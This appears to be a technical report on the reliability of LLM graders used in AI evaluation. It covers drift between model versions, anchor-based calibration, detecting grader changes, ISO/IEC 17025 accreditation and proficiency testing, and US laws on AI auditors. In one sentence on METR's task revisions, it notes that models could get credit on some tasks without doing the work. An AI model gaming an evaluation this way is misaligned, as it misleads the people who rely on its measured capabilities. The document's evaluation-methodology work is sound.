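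That result doesn't show that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable. The test compares the number of items that only the old version got right with the number that only the new version got right. If each were right on 50 items that the other got wrong, the test would find no difference, even though 100 verdicts had changed.

### The anchor test

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader with about 200 calls on anchors from its own field before it scores anything important. The evaluator asks three questions in turn.

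| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the grader lost resolution? | More than half the scores are the same, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new version |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Rescore the old items, or keep the old version |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions to accept or reject | Calibrate with the anchors |

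The sequence matters because calibration takes the least effort but doesn't help with a grader that gives everything the same score. For graders that worked properly, 16 to 24 anchors usually led to the same diagnosis as the full set of 48, provided they included both clean and flawed items. Of the eight-anchor sets drawn without ensuring this mix, 62% gave no measure of separation.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tested them unchanged on a new pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, its separation was still high at 3.11, and the versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions at an acceptance score of 6. Under the rule, these results called for calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and calibrating with the anchors reduced the disagreement from 32.7% to 19.1%.

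The test correctly detected a shift, but it greatly underestimated the consequences. The 12.5% disagreement came from only six of the 48 anchors, and with two fewer disagreements the rule would not have required calibration. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference from the larger pool, because the 95% interval for six in 48 is about 6% to 25%. Half of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed, so fewer of them probably lay close to the acceptance score, where a shift changes decisions.

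The published table also doesn't match the rule the researchers set, which used only separation and disagreement and not the question about order. The two GPT versions agreed with each other at 0.85 on the anchors, while each agreed with itself at 0.89 or 0.92. Under the published table, this would mean rescoring. The same is true of Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a change of origin. Almost any real change lowers rank agreement a little, so a usable rule would have to specify how much reordering is too much.

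### Essay graders and small anchor sets

The number of anchors needed depends on how large a shift matters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and all five replacements changed the average score by more than chance would explain. The table also gives each version's correlation with human scores.

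| Replacement | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Correlation measures how well two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding the same number to every score in one set doesn't change it. A school that chose its grader by correlation would have considered Sonnet 4.6 a slight improvement on 4.5. If it had switched between one year and the next, its pupils would have seemed to lose 133 points. The two Sonnet replacements also shifted scores in opposite directions, so a company's past updates are a poor guide to its next one.

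To detect a shift, an evaluator can have both versions score the same essays and test whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The differences between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. Even with a standard deviation of 47, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, which is too large to reliably detect a 19-point shift. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points.

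Correcting the shift also requires human scores. Sunkavalli measured each grader's average error on a set of human-scored "anchor" essays, then subtracted it from that grader's scores for other essays. Across the graders, the typical error on a single essay fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten, and large errors on individual essays remained.

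The correction worked much better for averages. Setting a separate offset for each version with 100 anchor essays removed almost all of the false 133-point fall, and the remaining error would be within 13 points in 95% of cases. Anchors therefore help an evaluator who reports a rate or an average more than one who relies on single scores. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

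Sunkavalli's registered plan did not include these remedies. The human scores came from websites that don't identify their markers. The models ran on a commercial platform, so some of the shifts may have come from changes to the platform's software. Sunkavalli finished running Claude Sonnet 4 on the Portuguese essays, but its provider cut off access before it could be run on the English ones.

### Telling grader drift from system drift

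A provider may replace the model used as a grader without announcing it. If a chatbot's average score then falls, its developer has to find out whether the chatbot or the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* separates the two with 200 anchors, which are stored texts that people have labelled. After every five new answers, the current grader re-scores one anchor, and a program records how far the score is from the human label. Changes in the chatbot can't affect this gap because the texts and labels are fixed, so if the gap changes, the grader has changed.

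A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single check of the gap. Someone who repeats the test after every observation will eventually get an alarm by chance. In the experiment, a conventional test that used only the most recent observations raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

*Who Drifted* replaces this test with a kind of betting. The program starts with a stake of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies it by

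$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

where $g$ is the current gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $q_0$ is the average gap at the start, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, the expected value of this factor is 1, so the program cannot expect to make money. The chance that its stake will ever reach 100 is then at most 1%, however often someone looks. With two directions and five scoring criteria there are ten such bets, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 10%.

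A similar process monitors the chatbot's own scores for a drop. If it raises an alarm, the program checks whether the anchors have already triggered one or do so within the next 300 answers. If so, the program concludes that the grader changed, and otherwise that the chatbot did.

The experiment included two real grader changes. In the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs on an AI assistant's answers and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 answers, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. In the second, the same grader received a stricter prompt, which lowered scores and could make the assistant look worse. The program correctly identified the grader change in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant's answers. Half of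 those 120 runs also included a real decline in the assistant.

The 60 runs all used the same new grader on random samples of the same 1,498 answers, so they show only how reliably the method detects those particular changes, and it might do better or worse with a different replacement. The first change was also an easy case for attribution, because the main alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient grader could not set it off.

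If the grader and the chatbot change at the same time, the method reports only the grader's change, and the developer has to recalibrate before finding out that the chatbot changed too. Detection is also slow. After the switch to the new Gemini version, the chatbot typically gave almost 500 more answers before the alarm. The grader scored only about 30% of them to save money, but a developer who had used those scores would have to review them.

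### A procedure for replacing a grader

The lot check used in clinical laboratories provides most of what an evaluator needs to check results after replacing a grader. Grading stored text takes few resources, and the text does not spoil, so the evaluator can compare thousands of answers, whereas a hospital compares a few blood samples.

The evaluator sets an acceptance limit before running the new grader. For the example chatbot, the developer might decide that an error of more than 1 percentage point in the corrected rate could affect the release decision. If the error with the new grader is within that limit, the evaluator can keep using the old correction.

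Both graders then score the same stored answers. For the 2,000 answers in the example, the results might be:

| | New grader flags | New grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old grader flags** | 96 | 24 |
| **Old grader passes** | 62 | 1,818 |

The new grader flags 38 more answers than the old one, which raises the flagged rate by 1.9 percentage points. Dividing this increase by the old grader's J of 0.83 shows that keeping the old correction would cause an error of 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.56. The new grader therefore fails the check, and the evaluator has to recalibrate it.

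A smaller shift would be hard to judge with this sample. Under the power formula from EP26, the evaluator would have to reject any measured error above about 0.3 points to have a 90% chance of catching a true error of 1 point. Random disagreement alone would then make most harmless replacements fail. With 10,000 stored answers, the rejection limit could be about 0.7 points, and a replacement with no real shift would fail less than 1% of the time.

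Experts need to label only the 86 answers on which the two graders disagree, and they should not know which grader flagged which answer. Where the graders agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those answers don't affect the difference between their error rates. The experts might find that 57 of the 62 newly flagged answers are harmless, as are 19 of the 24 that the new grader no longer flags. The new grader would then raise 38 more false alarms than the old one and catch the same number of harmful answers. The 86 labels would give the change in specificity with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 from running both graders on the 400 harmless anchors.

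Labelling the answers on which the two graders disagree can't reveal mistakes that both make, and it carries over any error in the old grader's calibration. The evaluator therefore also runs the new grader on the anchors and compares its labels with the experts' original ones. This comparison prevents small changes from accumulating, as they can from one reagent lot to the next. If the evaluator has kept the first grader's labels for the stored answers, it can also compare every later grader's labels with them, even after the provider has withdrawn the first grader.

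Zhang and Yang's three actions need adapting for a grader that only answers yes or no. If the grader has lost resolution, its J is close to zero, for example because it flags almost nothing, and the evaluator should withhold it. If only the origin has moved, the new grader mostly adds flags or mostly removes them, and the evaluator can correct the reported rate using new error rates from the anchors. If the order has changed, many flags move to different answers. To judge whether the 24 dropped flags in the example are many, the evaluator should run the old grader twice on the same answers and see how often it contradicts itself.

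A change of order doesn't necessarily make the overall rate wrong, because the new error rates account for it. But the new grader's mistakes may fall on a different kind of request or a different chatbot's style of answer. An evaluator who wants to compare two chatbots, or report on one kind of request, should therefore rescore both sets of answers with the new grader and use separate error rates for each.

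If results have already gone out, the evaluator needs to review them. When an evaluator discovers that the model behind a grader's name has changed, every result since the last good anchor check is in doubt, unless the provider's records show when the change happened. If the answers are still stored, the evaluator can recalibrate the new grader, recompute the rates, and see which ones cross the limit. If the change lowered the flagged rate, the evaluator should recheck results that narrowly passed first. If the change raised the rate, a developer may have held back or altered a chatbot for no reason.

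The stored records have to include more than final labels. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two graders debated which of two answers was better. Pairing a weak grader with a strong one appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points after the first round. But when the program could not read a grader's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers had not kept the original outputs or a record of these failures, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from the program. They now recommend reporting how many outputs the program could read and what it did with the rest.

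### METR's reissued results

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, has reissued published results in this way. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also changed or removed other tasks, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. It moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

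METR had changed the tasks and the harness, so old and new results might have differed even for the same model. It therefore re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with the new tasks and harness, and readers can now make most comparisons within one version. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated results page, lists the 1.0 figures alongside the 1.1 figures and links to the raw data and analysis code, so someone who cited a 1.0 figure in 2025 can still find it and see what replaced it.

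A second revision changed only the calculation. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, with a regularization penalty that keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes a mistake in how METR had applied this penalty. Fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

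A correction that affects some models more than others also changes the trend. For example, horizons that appeared to grow from 10 minutes to 320 over two years would have doubled every 4.8 months. Lowering only the last figure by 20%, to 256 minutes, lengthens the doubling time to 5.1 months. Anyone who used the old figures to forecast when models would manage week-long tasks would have to redo the forecast, even if the correction barely changed the horizon of the model they cared about.

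METR will probably change its scale again. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of them. The horizons of those models then depend on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR needs longer tasks, and to connect the new scale to the old one, it will have to run some of the same models on both task sets while it still has access to them.

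## ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and its use for AI evaluators

METR chose for itself how to revise its scale, which models to rerun and what to publish. Laboratories that calibrate thermometers or test food often work under outside rules. Many hold *accreditation*, which means that an independent body has examined their staff, equipment and methods against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, last revised in 2017. Lawmakers who want outsiders to check AI systems need a comparable way to identify competent evaluators.

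### What the standard requires of a laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 lists what a laboratory needs so that other people can rely on its results. The list is the same whether the laboratory weighs gold or tests radios, and it does not specify how to make any particular measurement.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to check that its equipment works before using it, and to calibrate it if its accuracy affects the results. Between calibrations, the laboratory must run intermediate checks if it needs them to stay confident in the equipment, but it can choose the checks and how often to run them. The refrigerator inspector's ice bath is one such check, and re-scoring a few anchors would be another for a grader. In July 2026, A2LA, an American accreditation body, explained how the standard applies to highly automated tests.

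ISO/IEC 17025 requires results to be traceable, to SI units if possible. If not, it accepts other references, including certified reference materials and clearly described methods that suit the purpose. A chatbot safety test would have to use a non-SI reference, either expert labels or a published procedure.

A laboratory that designs its own test method must *validate* it, which means gathering evidence that the method suits its intended use. A laboratory that follows a published standard method only has to verify that it can carry the method out properly. Most AI evaluators design their own tests, so they would have to validate them. If they later changed a validated test, for example by replacing a grader, they would have to determine the effect of the change and validate the test again if necessary.

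A laboratory must authorise, document and test any changes to the software that handles its data, even commercial software, and confirm that the software does what the method requires. A2LA gives the example of measuring a plastic's stiffness from the slope of a curve of force against stretch. The American standard ASTM D638 takes the slope of a line from the start of the curve to a point on it, while the international standard ISO 527 takes the slope between two points further along. A laboratory that tests to ISO 527 with software that calculates the ASTM slope has not followed the method, even if its testing machine works correctly. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by using a harness that counts unanswered prompts as harmless when the method excludes them.

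Laboratories must also evaluate the uncertainty of their results. Where the test method makes a rigorous calculation impossible, they can estimate it from theory or experience. If the customer wants a pass-or-fail verdict, the laboratory needs a documented *decision rule* for taking the uncertainty into account. The example chatbot, with a harmful rate of 4.8% ± 2.1 percentage points, would pass a 5% limit if the rule compares only the central figure with the limit, but fail if the rule requires the whole interval to lie below 5%. Both rules can be reasonable, but the reader of the report needs to know which one the laboratory used.

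Another clause covers the test system as a whole, including the people and the reporting. It requires the laboratory to monitor the validity of its results and record the data so that it can detect trends. According to A2LA, some automated radio tests fall short of this requirement. They measure and correct for signal loss in their own cables but typically don't record the measurements, so no one can see whether the loss is growing. An AI evaluation harness that retries failed grader calls without logging them would have the same weakness.

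When work goes wrong, such as when a calibration fails, an accredited laboratory must decide whether to stop testing or withhold reports, assess the effect on earlier results, and notify customers if necessary. Someone on staff must also be able to judge whether an odd result matters. A2LA worries about technicians who can click "run" but would not notice an overloaded instrument. In an AI laboratory, someone would have to notice a grader that gives nearly every answer the same score.

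### Who assesses a laboratory, and for what

A laboratory applies to an accreditation body, usually a national one. As IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* explains, the laboratory first chooses the tests and methods it wants recognized. Assessors then examine its management and its technical competence. They return at regular intervals, and the body can suspend or withdraw accreditation.

The approved list of tests, called the *scope of accreditation*, is very specific. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) for a laboratory in Bellaterra, Spain, has eight pages of tests on vehicle and electrical components, each with the methods the laboratory may use. For one test of resistance to radio interference, it lists both ISO 11452-2 and the 2004 edition of that standard. For an AI evaluator, the version of a grader presumably matters enough to list as well.

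Accreditation means that a laboratory has been assessed as competent to carry out the tests in its scope. It does not guarantee that any one result is correct, since assessors see only some of the work and an accredited laboratory can still mix up two samples. It also doesn't cover work outside the scope. The Spanish laboratory may be excellent at testing batteries for fire safety, but a customer can rely on its accreditation for that test only if the scope lists it.

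Accreditation bodies have to trust one another for results to be accepted abroad, so they evaluate each other's work, and those that pass join a mutual recognition arrangement. Laboratory accreditation bodies used to do this through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), and certification had a separate organisation. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both on 1 January 2026. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, reports that the new organisation brings together accreditation bodies and other interested parties from 142 countries and that its Multilateral Recognition Arrangement replaces the two older agreements. According to NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), Global ACI has paused its new mark until it completes trademark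 registrations, and reports with the ILAC mark remain valid.

Medical laboratories have their own standard, ISO 15189, which resembles ISO/IEC 17025 but also covers the steps before and after the test, such as taking the sample from the right patient and advising doctors on what a result means. It requires a laboratory to verify the performance of each new reagent lot before using it or releasing results. A laboratory can be accredited under it for blood grouping, which sorts samples into categories, so being categorical does not by itself rule out a label such as harmful or harmless.

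### Proficiency testing and the E_n score

A *proficiency test* checks a laboratory's work more directly than an assessor's reading of its procedures does. An organiser sends the same item, or closely matched ones, to several laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are expected to take part in such comparisons where suitable ones exist. ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisers.

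A common score divides the difference between the two results by its uncertainty:

$$E_n = \frac{x_{lab} - x_{ref}}{\sqrt{U_{lab}^2 + U_{ref}^2}}$$

Here $x_{lab}$ is the laboratory's result, $x_{ref}$ is the reference value, and each $U$ is an expanded uncertainty. The laboratory passes if $E_n$ is between −1 and 1.

Suppose the organiser asks for the example chatbot's harmful rate and has a reference value of 4.8% ± 2.1. One laboratory has switched to the newer grader, with its extra false alarms, but still uses the old correction. It grades 3,000 answers and reports 7.1% ± 2.0. Its score is

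$$E_n = \frac{7.1 - 4.8}{\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.1^2}} = \frac{2.3}{2.9} \approx 0.8$$

so it passes. Its result is almost half as high again as the reference value, and the cause is a plain mistake, but the two uncertainties are wide enough to hide it. Any result up to 7.7% would have passed. With both uncertainties halved, the same difference would give a score of 1.6, a clear failure.

A laboratory can also improve its score by claiming a larger uncertainty. If it stated ± 5.0, it could report 10% and still pass, with a score of 0.96. Organisers can guard against this by dividing the difference between the laboratory's result and the reference value by a standard deviation that they set, based on the accuracy users need. By convention, a result more than three of these standard deviations from the reference fails. If a developer cannot tolerate an error of more than 1 percentage point, the organiser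 might set the standard deviation at 0.5 points, which would put the laboratory's original result 4.6 standard deviations from the reference. Such a strict test would require a reference value much more precise than 4.8% ± 2.1.

The $E_n$ formula assumes that the two results have independent errors. If the laboratory and the organiser took their corrections from the same calibration certificate, the certificate's error in specificity would largely cancel in the difference between their results. The uncertainty of that difference would then be about 1.8 points instead of 2.9, and the score would be 1.3, so the same two results would fail instead of pass.

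An organiser could avoid most of these difficulties by having experts label every item in a fixed set of, say, 2,000 stored answers. Each laboratory would grade the same set, so the reference value would have no sampling error, and its only uncertainty would come from the experts' mistakes and the unclear cases. But the organiser would have to keep the labels secret, and the test would check only the grading. To check the rest of the harness, every laboratory would have to run the same frozen model.

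Laboratories may also take more care when they know they are being tested. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest mixing test cases into AI evaluators' ordinary work where possible, so that the evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

### The precedent of cybersecurity testing

Cybersecurity laboratories already work under ISO/IEC 17025 and have some of the problems AI evaluators would have. They often report a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive instead of a number, and their tools change constantly. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (Gatri et al., 2026) describes an accredited laboratory in Tunisia that Gatri founded.

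The laboratory had trouble applying rules that suit physical measurement better than software testing. Its procedure judged its performance using $E_n$, but the formula requires a measurement uncertainty, which a "pass" verdict doesn't have. It had once compared verdicts with another laboratory, which was a more suitable check, but it had no plan to do so regularly. Its report template mentioned measurement uncertainty even for tests that had none. Assessors recorded these problems as minor faults, along with the laboratory's practice of issuing corrected reports under the same number as the originals.

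To deal with changing tools, the laboratory saves an "evidence bundle" for each test, containing the raw output, the tools' versions and settings, the product's identity and the decision rules it applied. A list of file hashes, short codes calculated from each file's contents, reveals any later changes to the files. An AI evaluator could keep the records needed for a look-back in the same way.

The paper's main result concerns one assessment against a European security standard for connected consumer products. Of the 41 requirements that applied, the draft report marked 40 as inconclusive and one as failed. After a review, 38 passed, one failed and two remained inconclusive. The requirement that failed after the review was different from the one in the draft. It was mandatory, but the assessment had wrongly treated it as "not claimed".

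Gatri and colleagues credit clearer decision rules and better documentation for the change, since the review resolved doubts mainly by adding evidence rather than by running more tests. A clear verdict with its evidence attached is easier to audit, but it may still be wrong. The paper reports no independent retest of the 37 requirements that went from inconclusive to passed, and a laboratory too eager to please its client could produce the same pattern. Gatri and colleagues present the figures only as a description of one case.

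AI evaluators would have an advantage when reporting a harmful rate, which has an uncertainty, so $E_n$ applies, with the cautions above. For single labels, a proficiency test could compare the laboratories' sensitivity and specificity.

### What exists for AI in 2026

Accredited testing of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, is the closest parallel to accredited testing of a chatbot. Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing* reports that BixeLab became the first biometrics laboratory accredited to evaluate systems under ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, which covers differences in performance between demographic groups. Biometric testing has a reference that testing for harmfulness lacks, because the laboratory can know who its test subjects are and count the system's errors.

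A laboratory's scope of accreditation could also include other published methods. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) mentions ISO/IEC TS 4213 for measuring how well a machine-learning system sorts items into categories, ISO/IEC 24029-2 for the robustness of neural networks, and IEEE 3129 for image recognition services. None of them explains how to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. But a grader also sorts items into categories, so a laboratory could plausibly use the ISO/IEC TS 4213 method to test it.

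Some accreditations with "AI" in the title do not cover testing. UKAS accredited the British standards organisation BSI to certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, not how its model behaved in a test. In the United States, ANAB (2025) extended the accreditation of Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to additional industrial, robotics and agricultural standards. The lab is accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, whose work relies more on professional judgement than testing does.

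Accreditation bodies have also begun to consider AI tools used inside the laboratory, a category that includes graders. UKAS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) calls for a technical description of any such system, covering its tasks, how it works and its training data. An evaluator who rents a grader from a commercial provider can describe the task but usually knows little about the training data. The evaluator might have to rely on error rates from a labelled reference set instead.

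National AI institutes have run joint tests, which are a step towards proficiency testing. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in which they all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The institutes used these exercises to compare and improve their methods. They didn't score one another against a reference value, so they could find disagreements but couldn't tell from the comparison which institute was right.

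In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are largely responsible for developing AI evaluation methods. Keller and colleagues, who work there, list as open questions many of the things an assessor would want to check, including how to identify every source of uncertainty in an evaluation, how to combine results from different tests, and what a report should contain. They also note that some published benchmark results have no error bars.

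Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these properties, working with organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities". However, it sets no requirements for the laboratories that would use these methods.

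Metrology institutes see limits to that role. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from Britain's institute, NPL, offers help with reference data sets, uncertainty and test methods. It says that the continuing assessment of AI products is probably outside the institutes' remit, and that their thoroughness can make it hard to keep up with the field. NPL could therefore supply the labelled answers for a proficiency test while other organisations did the evaluating.

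### Laws on AI auditors

American states have started to pass laws on AI evaluators before anyone has settled how to recognise a good one. Several of these laws use the term *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for an outside body that checks whether an AI system meets stated criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compare the main measures:

| Measure | Status | What it does | Who decides which evaluators qualify |
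|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No body named |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Lets evaluators apply for official IVO status | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
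| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Sets up a trial with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Would require checks of the largest developers every six months | Department of Commerce |

The Illinois law creates the firmest demand because it will require developers of the most advanced models to have audits of how they assess catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. If nobody else defines competence, the developer that hires the auditor will in practice be the first to judge whether the auditor is competent.

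*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from California Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, under which no developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), with requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence. According to a bill summary published by CalMatters, AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or carrying out certain AI audits from January 2029 without registering, and will let members of the public report misconduct by registered auditors. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These rules can help expose dishonest auditors, but unless somebody also tests auditors' work, they are less likely to reveal that an honest auditor's grader misses, say, 40% of harmful answers.

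Elsewhere, developers mostly assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Of these, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they give developers a choice. Dubai's international financial centre has the most detailed arrangements for outside certification, and its data protection commissioner already had the power to accredit certification bodies.

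### Whether accreditation would come too early

Supporters of accreditation can point to those gaps. Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028, and ISO/IEC 17025 already has assessors, an appeals process and recognition abroad. The standard also addresses replaced graders fairly directly, because an accredited evaluator would have to validate the new grader, record the change and review earlier results if something had gone wrong. Evaluators can now skip all of these steps without breaking any rule.

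The objection to accreditation is that it would give official standing to methods that don't work. Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation, stress that a method can be applied properly and still be invalid. They point to official reviews of the evidence behind established forensic methods. In one such review, in 2016, a panel of scientific advisers to the US president found that bite-mark comparison, which qualified experts had used and courts had accepted for decades, fell far short of scientific standards.

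AI evaluation has already had a similar case. A laboratory accredited to run SWE-bench Verified in 2025 could have run the benchmark exactly as published, kept perfect records and passed every inspection, even though at least 16% of the tasks were faulty. Accreditation might have kept the benchmark in use longer, because a laboratory that has paid to have a method assessed has a reason to keep selling it.

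ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation, and assessors can refuse a method that lacks it. How well this works depends on whether assessors can recognize good evidence. They can for a new test of steel, but nobody has agreed on what would count as validation for a test of whether a chatbot is safe to release, so an assessor might have little to rely on beyond the laboratory's own argument. Kalkar and colleagues observe that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

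One proposal is to recognise AI evaluators in stages. An oversight body would begin with what it can check now, such as expertise, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, and would add approved methods as researchers validate them. Recognition would cover particular kinds of work, as a laboratory's scope of accreditation does. If no reliable method existed for a question, the evaluator would have to disclose that. A finding would apply only to the version of the system that the evaluator tested.

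ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to be impartial, but it would still let AI developers choose and pay their evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. An accredited laboratory would have less room to produce a flattering result, because its methods and decision rules would be on record, but developers could still choose the laboratory with the most lenient ones. Kalkar and colleagues instead want developers to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would assign the evaluators.

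The objection is convincing for broad claims such as "this chatbot is safe", but much weaker for narrow tasks with a reference to check against. A laboratory's first scope might cover only estimating the share of harmful replies among single-turn English answers, under one version of a policy, with an uncertainty of no more than 2 percentage points. Assessors could test the laboratory with labelled answers it had never seen. Accreditation bodies can also grant a *flexible scope*, which lets a laboratory introduce new versions of a method, such as a new grader, without a new assessment each time, once assessors have approved its procedure for validating them. The scope would still not cover languages, agents or kinds of harm outside the reference set, so developers would need to rely on unaccredited evidence for those.

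## Where learned graders depart from measuring instruments

An AI grader has some advantages over instruments such as balances and thermometers. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and a file of weights doesn't wear out. Anyone can also make an exact copy of the file, which was impossible with the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram, and check the copy bit by bit.

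An evaluator can also repeat old measurements. An evaluator who kept last March's answers can grade them again today with any available grader, whereas a refrigerator inspector can't retake last March's temperature.

These advantages depend on continued access to the weights. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of bias in graders, had to use Gemini 2.0 for one experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. Scores can also vary when the weights are fixed. Zhang and Yang's graders sometimes ranked the same proposals quite differently on a second run. Repeat grading averages out that scatter, but not the errors that come from how the grader learned its task.

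### Errors that depend on the answer

A stretched tape measure has the same percentage error, say 1%, on every shelf it measures. A learned grader's error can vary from answer to answer, because the grader reads the whole answer and its label can be affected by length, tone, language and layout. Error rates measured on one chatbot's answers are averages over that chatbot's mix of these features, so they may not apply to another chatbot, which will have a different mix.

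Suppose the example grader's specificity of 0.98 is an average of 0.99 on short answers and 0.89 on long ones, because 90% of the old chatbot's harmless answers were short. A new chatbot has the same harmful rate of 4.8%, but half of its harmless answers are long. The grader's specificity drops to 0.94, so it flags 9.8% of the answers. Applying the old correction then gives an estimated harmful rate of 9.4%, almost twice the true rate.

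A mismatch of this kind does more damage when the grader is poor. Suppose, as in Fiedler's simulations, that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal. An evaluator calibrates it on system A, where Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is $J_A$, and then uses that calibration for system B, where it is $J_B$. If B's true accuracy is $\theta_B$, the corrected figure is wrong by

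$$\frac{J_B - J_A}{J_A}\left(\theta_B - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For a system that is 70% accurate, a change in J from 0.80 to 0.85 causes an error of about 1 percentage point, while a change from 0.10 to 0.15 causes an error of 10 points. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

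The same difficulty can arise between subjects. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) asks whether a calibration curve fitted on one task carries over to another, which it says earlier studies of graders' confidence had not tested. It adds that the curve can fail to carry over even when nobody is trying to exploit the grader.

Metrologists would call this problem a lack of commutability, with the reference answers corresponding to the freeze-dried serum and the new chatbot's answers to patients' blood. They would call the effect of length *interference*, because something other than the measurand changes the reading. The evaluator has to include the new system's answers in the calibration, just as a laboratory has to test patient samples. But a hospital can usually assume that next year's blood will be much like this year's, while a new chatbot may write in a way that no earlier one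 did.

Separate error rates for each kind of answer can reduce the work, but the evaluator has to suspect which features matter before measuring their effect. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a grader's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. In the example, separate figures for long and short answers would bring the estimate back to 4.8%. However, if 90% of the 400 harmless reference answers are short, only 40 are long, so the specificity of 0.89 for long answers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The new chatbot's overall specificity would then be uncertain by about 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the old one.

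### Choosing reference examples by distance

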